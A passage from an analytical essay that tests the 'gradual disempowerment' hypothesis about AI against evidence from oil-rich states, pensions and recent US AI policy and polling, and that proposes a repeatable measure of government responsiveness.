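Haber and Menaldo's larger models did include countries without oil, but Andersen and Ross reply that most of the data come from years when oil could hardly have had the predicted effect. Only four countries produced significant amounts in 1949, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts, which raised their share of oil profits from about 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

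Andersen and Ross seem to be right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. They also admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. For instance, the collapse of Soviet power allowed a group of eastern European countries with little oil to become democracies at about the same time.

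In another footnote, Andersen and Ross cite studies that found oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. This is the most important detail for AI because the hypothesis is about people losing influence they already have, while most of the oil evidence is about people failing to gain it.

### Falling production, Brazilian towns and Guyana

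If oil money lets governments ignore people, governments should ignore them less as the money runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about nine points out of 100 relative to the trend among these producers, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. In line with the theory, government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. These countries were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

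This is some evidence that disempowerment can be reversed, since people who had little influence gained some after the money began to run out. But AI doesn't run out the way oil fields do, so a government living on AI revenue might never need its taxpayers again.

Brazil provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. A national formula gives towns a share of offshore oil royalties based on their location, their population and the oil price, none of which a mayor can control. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 towns and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions that could check them were weak. In those towns, politicians hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Turnout also rose, which could be mistaken for a sign of healthier democracy. However,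 the formula did not determine which towns had weak institutions, so other differences between the towns could explain why the effect varied.

Guyana has oil and a recent political crisis, but the oil may not have caused the crisis. ExxonMobil discovered oil there in 2015, and it already supplies over 37% of government revenue. Between 2018 and 2020 the government delayed elections and then refused for five months to accept defeat. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, attribute this to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country, and point out that it happened before oil production was fully under way. Some researchers reply that the expectation of oil money can do harm before the money arrives. That is possible, but then trouble either before or after an oil boom would count as evidence for the resource curse.

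In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide that varied a lot by region and institutions. Brooks and Kurtz (2022) warn in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that researchers measure rents badly and that this affects their results. For now, the best reading is probably that oil has a moderate effect on democracy that depends on local conditions.

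### Norway and the importance of timing

Norway found large oil reserves in 1969, after more than sixty years as a stable democracy with capable officials and an active press. It put much of the income into a national fund now worth over $300,000 per person, and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Terry Lynn Karl argued in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) that Norway's existing institutions limited the scramble for oil money, and that the country was already rich enough not to need new revenue urgently.

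Norway isn't a complete exception. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not.

This suggests that timing matters. Norwegians decided how to control the oil money while their government still depended on their taxes, and before anyone had grown powerful by controlling it. If AI is similar, laws about who receives and controls AI revenue are more likely to last when they pass before that revenue becomes large. Countries that wait would have to bargain with people who already have the money.

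However, Norway's government never stopped needing its people. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults work. Norway's example shows that good institutions can withstand a large windfall, but not that they would survive if the government no longer depended on its people economically, since that dependence may have helped sustain them.

Timor-Leste suggests that a head start may not be essential. It was poor and recently freed from Indonesian occupation when it became independent in 2002, and it soon relied on oil and gas for most of its revenue. It has remained a democracy, apparently in large part because its main parties were committed to democracy.

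### Whether pensioners show that votes are enough

Democracies already spend heavily on people whose work they no longer need. OECD countries spent an average of about 7.7% of GDP on public pensions in 2019, and Italy spent about 16%. Pensioners can't strike, but they can vote, and about 75% of American citizens aged 65 and over did so in the 2024 presidential election, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24.

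Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 2004 that democracies spent about as much on pensions as non-democracies with similar incomes and age structures. This suggests that votes alone do not secure this money. If they did, pensions would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Pensions also benefit people still working, because most of them expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their parents.

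People who can vote but have little record of paid work tend to get less from the government than retired workers do. In January 2026 the average retired American worker received about $2,071 a month from Social Security, which payroll taxes mostly fund. The maximum federal payment to an individual under Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a programme for old or disabled people with very little money, was $994. SSI recipients are also a smaller and poorer group, and poor people vote less, so work history may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a claim earned through work is worth more than a vote alone.

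A working majority also pays for most of these transfers. Suppose a country has 60 workers and 20 pensioners, and pays each pensioner half the average wage. That takes 10 wages, or about 17% of what the workers earn. If automation leaves 10 workers and 70 people receiving the same payment, the bill is 35 wages, three and a half times what the workers earn. AI could produce enough to cover this, but its owners would have to pay, and too few workers would be left to pressure them by striking.

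Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. The dividend has survived for over forty years, which is some evidence that voters can protect such payments. But after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskan politicians have fought over the dividend's size ever since, much as Duvenaud would expect.

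Pensions therefore show that a minority can stop working and keep its income and influence, which both hypotheses allow for. Nobody has yet seen whether a majority could do the same.

### How closely AI resembles oil

Oil states still need soldiers to defend the ruler, officials to run the government and some workers to extract the oil. Full automation could remove all these needs, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

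Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers also provide welfare when they face a serious threat to their survival, such as revolt. They contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person and long-serving autocrats. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. An automated police force could remove the threat of revolt, and with it this reason to provide welfare. Omanis became healthier without gaining much power, so their experience fits relative disempowerment even though it counts against absolute disempowerment.

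The Gulf states complicate the idea that being needed protects people. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet they can't vote and have far fewer rights than citizens. A government can depend on workers as a group and still ignore them if it can deport and replace each one.

In other ways, AI is less like oil. Private companies own most of it, whereas oil's harm to democracy appeared only after governments took control of the profits. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies might become too attentive to those companies, which would be bad for citizens but isn't the rentier mechanism. AI companies also sell to people and businesses at home, so for now they need customers with money. And AI is spreading early in rich democracies, which oil seems to have harmed least.

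### How far the record should move belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. The combined evidence from autocracies since 1980, declining oil producers and Brazilian towns might have a probability of 70% if this is true and 30% if it is false. That person should then raise their estimate from 50% to 70%.

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis depends on the stronger claim that even an established democracy would stop representing people within a few decades of no longer needing them. Suppose someone gives this claim a probability of 0.30. The survival of democracy in Norway and similar countries might have a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, which would lower the claim's probability to about 0.21. The drop is small because those countries still needed their people in many other ways.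 For the hypothesis as a whole, the results from oil states roughly offset each other, so someone who started at 0.30 should stay close to it.

Guyana should provide more evidence by 2036, with elections due in 2030 and 2035. Suppose oil supplies at least half of government revenue by then. Suppose also that the probability of the governing party losing one of these elections and handing over power within three months is 0.2 if governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need, and 0.4 if they don't. Such a handover would lower belief in the weaker claim that governments listen less to these people from 0.70 to about 0.54. Without a handover, belief would rise only to about 0.76, because ethnic voting could keep the party in office regardless of the oil money.

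## United States AI policy as a test of government responsiveness

*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that companies which gain from AI will use their wealth to sway policy and public opinion. The United States is a good place to check this because its government still needs its people's taxes but also governs the world's richest AI companies. If the argument is right, government responsiveness, meaning how closely policy follows what citizens want, should decline as the AI industry grows.

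By December 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted stricter rules for advanced AI, and Congress had passed none. Political scientists had reported a similar gap between public opinion and American policy as a whole years before AI companies had much money. Congress's inaction on AI is therefore weak evidence of gradual disempowerment unless the government has become less responsive.

### How much influence Americans had before AI

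The best-known estimate comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens's team had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income). They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

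Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted what the government did when considered separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens dropped from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get what they want mainly when the affluent want it too.

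Affluent and average citizens nearly always want the same policies. Support in the two income groups has a correlation of 0.94, so it is very hard to work out which group the government is following. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which he set each group's influence. When he gave average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of runs. He estimates that a true value of 0.41 is about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result. Someone who initially thought the two values equally probable should therefore still give 0.41 a probability of about 0.29.

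Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked at who prevails when the middle and the affluent disagree. Majorities of the two groups took the same side on 89.6% of the questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only they favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

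Gilens had also used another method, which kept only the policies where support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can hide influence that really exists. An invented example makes the problem visible:

| Support among poorer people | Adopted, where the affluent like the policy more | Adopted, where the affluent like it less | Adopted overall |
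|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 of 100 | No such policies | 35% |
| 50% | 45 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 35% |
| 70% | No such policies | 35 of 100 | 35% |

In both middle columns, the government adopts more policies as support among poorer people rises, but in the last column their support seems to make no difference. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns argues that the income groups are too alike for these data to separate them, so he treats the public as one group. He finds that policy follows the public about as closely as it follows business groups.

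In a 2026 blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on how much this changes. Policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do, which Gelman thought sounded close to the original finding. Enns doubts that this pattern gives the affluent an advantage, because it includes policies that most of them opposed. The two agree that we can't learn anything about the very rich from the data. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers might earn together. The people who own and run AI companies are far richer, and nobody has a comparable baseline for their influence.

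The government's starting level of responsiveness is uncertain, somewhere between almost none and a moderate amount. People who believe Gilens and Page should expect the government to ignore popular AI proposals even if gradual disempowerment is false, while people who believe their critics should expect it to adopt some. The two groups would interpret a low adoption rate in 2036 differently, but a large fall from today's rate should worry both.

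Average citizens may also have gotten their way in the past because the affluent happened to agree with them. If so, they would lose out once the two groups wanted different things. AI could cause such a split, for example if most people lived on wages or benefits while a few lived on AI profits. Researchers should therefore track how closely the groups agree, as well as which group gets its way.

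### What Americans say they want

Few national issues produce majorities as large as AI does. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% would not. The poll also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

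Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 66% support for more regulation, up six points since December 2025, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. In a Harvard/Harris poll covered in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. KPRC AM 950's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reports 68% support for a formal review of advanced models.

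Voters have no obvious way to turn these views into law. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. But 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. A government can more safely ignore a majority that has nobody else to vote for. Navigator Research also found that people rank AI below inflation and the economy as a priority.

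These polls probably overstate how much people would give up for stricter rules. A safety standard is easy to favour when the question mentions slower development but not, for instance, a lower pension or a lost contract in one's own town.

### What governments have done

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Several of the largest technology companies lobbied for this moratorium. In a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, voters opposed it by about three to one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

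Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened in it to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law overriding many state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so after losing in Congress, the companies that wanted the moratorium got only part of what they wanted from the president.

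States meanwhile kept legislating, and 38 of them adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but a year later signed a milder one that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Both states gave the public a law, but one that was easier on the industry than the original bill.

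Congress has acted on one AI harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and several large technology companies supported it.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which resembles the formal review that 68% of people supported.

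Local governments have moved faster, especially on data centres. A Gallup survey in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant (Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026)). TechRadar reported that in a separate poll of registered voters, opposition was 75% by August and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.

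Pennsylvania shows how public opposition to data centres can affect politicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the state's final budget left out proposed moratoriums on data centres, even though 42% of voters said the issue would affect their choice for governor. Only 24% approved of how Governor Josh Shapiro was handling it. In August he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found politicians of both parties across the country reversing their support for data centres. According to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, fourteen states were considering moratoriums.

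A local refusal does not always stop a project. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, and the developer went ahead outside the city with a design that would use much less water. Residents changed the project's terms but did not get what most of them had asked for.

The quickest restrictions came from school districts, which could act without Congress. In September 2026 New York City, the country's largest district, banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

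| Position with majority support | Support | Outcome by early December 2026 | Do leading AI companies agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | 86% | Bills in Congress, none yet law | Some do |
| A bipartisan agency to regulate AI | 74% | Bills would create a regulator, none yet law | Some do |
| No moratorium on state AI laws | About three to one | Congress dropped it; the president is challenging state laws | Mostly not |
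| No data centre nearby | About 57% to 75% | Some refusals and new limits; many projects continue | No |

The public has so far done at least as well on positions that companies oppose as on positions that some companies share. Four rows are far too few to establish a pattern, but this result would be unexpected if companies already controlled the outcome. Another possible explanation is that the public mainly succeeded in stopping things, which American institutions make much easier than passing a law.

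### Whether money bends opinion

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent for companies turning economic power into political and cultural power. Tobacco companies spent decades influencing lawmakers and the public. The American government's best-known warning about smoking came in 1964, and Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009. But smoking fell from about 42% of adults in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. The industry delayed the response for decades but did not prevent it, so this example offers some support to both sides.

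AI companies and investors have started spending on politics. In August 2025 a group that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Support for regulation has risen, though it should have fallen if such spending sways public opinion. Nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

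This is evidence against a fast version of the prediction about opinion, but not against the slow version, in which AI systems themselves eventually shape what people hear and believe. A later fall in support for regulation would also be ambiguous, because people might worry less if AI turned out to be safe. Researchers could distinguish this from corporate influence by checking whether opinion changed most where companies advertised most.

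The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

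According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some basis, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But a company's support for an idea doesn't make it bad for people, and the public wants much of what Amodei proposes.

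If Congress passed his plan in 2027, a proponent of gradual disempowerment could say that AI companies had written their own rules, while a critic could say that Congress had done what 86% of people wanted. Both hypotheses would predict the same vote, just as Gilens and Page's data could not separate middle-income people from the affluent. More useful evidence would come later if a regulator blocked a model its developer badly wanted to sell, since that would show that the government could overrule the company. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in 2026 does not show this because it was voluntary.

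### Whether people will notice and act

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI, disagree about how serious gradual disempowerment is. Some doubt the hypothesis because they think people would probably foresee the worst outcomes and act to prevent them, especially with advanced AI to help.

The polls support the first half of this. In 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but they are not necessarily worried about gradual disempowerment. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Opponents of data centres often worry about electricity bills, and a town can win that argument without anyone gaining influence over how AI is used. The answers about human control are closer to what the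 hypothesis describes.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that everyone can see the problem and still carry on, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter fits this reply fairly well. Its signatories work inside AI companies, understand the technology and want development to slow, but they asked for an international effort because they did not expect one company to achieve a slower pace alone.

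The reply also helps explain why schools and towns have imposed restrictions quickly while Congress has moved slowly. Schools hardly compete with one another over AI, and a town that turns away a data centre loses some tax revenue but survives. In Congress, opponents of restrictions can argue that China will take the lead. A binding national limit that lasted through several years of foreign competition would therefore support the sceptics much more than another hundred school bans.

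### Other reasons why Congress might do nothing

Congress often ignores large public majorities on issues unrelated to AI. In 2013 around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, but a bill to require them won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. An AI safety bill with 86% support could fail for the same reasons, including well-organised opponents and rules that let a minority block legislation.

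Legislation also usually moves too slowly for us to judge the outcome of the 2026 proposals yet. Bashir calculated from Gilens's data that when at least 80% of middle-income people favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years 47% of the time. On that record, a mandatory safety standard has slightly less than an even chance of becoming law by 2030. If it hasn't become law by then, and we give that failure a probability of 0.65 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.53 under its rival, belief in gradual disempowerment would rise only from 0.30 to about 0.34.

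The U.S. Democracy Threat Index tracks other problems in American democracy. If a president ignored Congress and the courts, government responsiveness might fall on every subject. Blaming AI for that would be a mistake, unless it fell more on subjects where AI companies had more at stake.

### A measure that researchers could repeat

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by applying one procedure to AI and to other subjects, at regular intervals:

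- Every two years, an independent panel lists specific AI proposals before national and state governments. It adds ideas that people suggest in open-ended surveys, because a company that keeps an idea out of the legislature has won without a vote.
- Before any polling, the panel records whether the five largest AI companies support or oppose each proposal.
- Pollsters ask a random sample about each one and mention its main cost. A proposal is majority-backed if at least 60% favour it and majority-opposed if at least 60% are against it.
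- Four years later, the panel checks whether a binding law or rule contains the proposal's main elements. Partial adoption counts as half. Gilens dropped 84 such cases, but for AI that would remove many compromises like New York's.
- The panel does the same for drug prices, energy and consumer finance, where companies also lobby hard.

The basic result is the share of majority-backed proposals that become law. By itself, it could mislead, because a government that passes a lot of laws will pass some popular ones by accident. When neither middle-income nor affluent people favoured a change, Bashir found, the government made it anyway 23% of the time. A better measure is:

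responsiveness = share of majority-backed proposals adopted − share of majority-opposed proposals adopted

To isolate AI, researchers would compare changes:

extra change for AI = change in responsiveness on AI − change in responsiveness on other subjects

Suppose responsiveness falls from 24 percentage points to 10 on AI and from 24 to 18 on the other subjects. That is a fall of 14 points on AI and 6 on the others, so the extra fall on AI is 8 points. If we looked only at AI, the industry's effect would seem almost twice as large.

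Britain would be a useful second country to study. It makes its own AI laws, and a government with a majority in Parliament can pass a bill in months, so a failure to act there is harder to blame on procedure. If responsiveness on AI fell in the United States but not in Britain, American politics would be the more likely cause. Germany or the Netherlands could also help, since researchers have already applied Gilens's approach in Europe. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a review of this research, reports that the European studies reached similar conclusions. Some of those studies may share the flaw that Enns identified, so researchers would need to reanalyse them before using them as a baseline.

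A reader of Gelman's exchange with Enns suggests looking at referendums, particularly in Switzerland, where voters can overturn laws that parliament has passed. Referendums avoid a weakness of polls because voters have to live with the result. If Swiss voters began overturning AI laws more often than other laws, parliament's AI laws would be moving further from what voters want.

### The trend that would count against the hypothesis

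Two rounds would fit before the end of 2036, one with polls in 2027 and 2028 and another with polls in 2031 and 2032. The most informative proposals are those that a majority supports and the largest AI companies oppose. The prediction that economic power bends policy would be in serious trouble if, between the two rounds:

- the American revenue of the largest AI companies had at least tripled after inflation;
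- the adopted share of these proposals had fallen by no more than five percentage points further than the share of similar proposals on other subjects;
- Britain showed about the same result;
- courts and regulators were enforcing most of the laws that had passed.

The revenue condition matters because a weak industry would not test the prediction. The other conditions would need a lot of data. With 300 AI proposals and 300 proposals on other subjects in each round, chance would typically shift the comparison by about six points. Congress considers too few proposals for that, so most would have to come from the states. Because states copy one another's bills, the real uncertainty would be larger, but a fall of 20 points should still be visible.

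If this pattern has a probability of 0.3 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.6 under the ordinary-technology hypothesis, finding it would lower belief in gradual disempowerment from 0.30 to about 0.18, and a completed study that did not find it would raise belief to about 0.43. The 0.3 is fairly high because the government will probably still need most people's work and taxes in 2036, and on Duvenaud's version of the hypothesis, the worst neglect begins only after the government stops needing them.

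Belief in gradual disempowerment should rise further if proposals with equal public support had very different fates depending on what AI companies wanted, and the gap widened as the companies grew. For example, the government might adopt half of the popular proposals that companies liked in both rounds, while its adoption rate for popular proposals they disliked fell from 40% to 10%. Neither slow legislation nor a general decline in democracy would easily explain that pattern.
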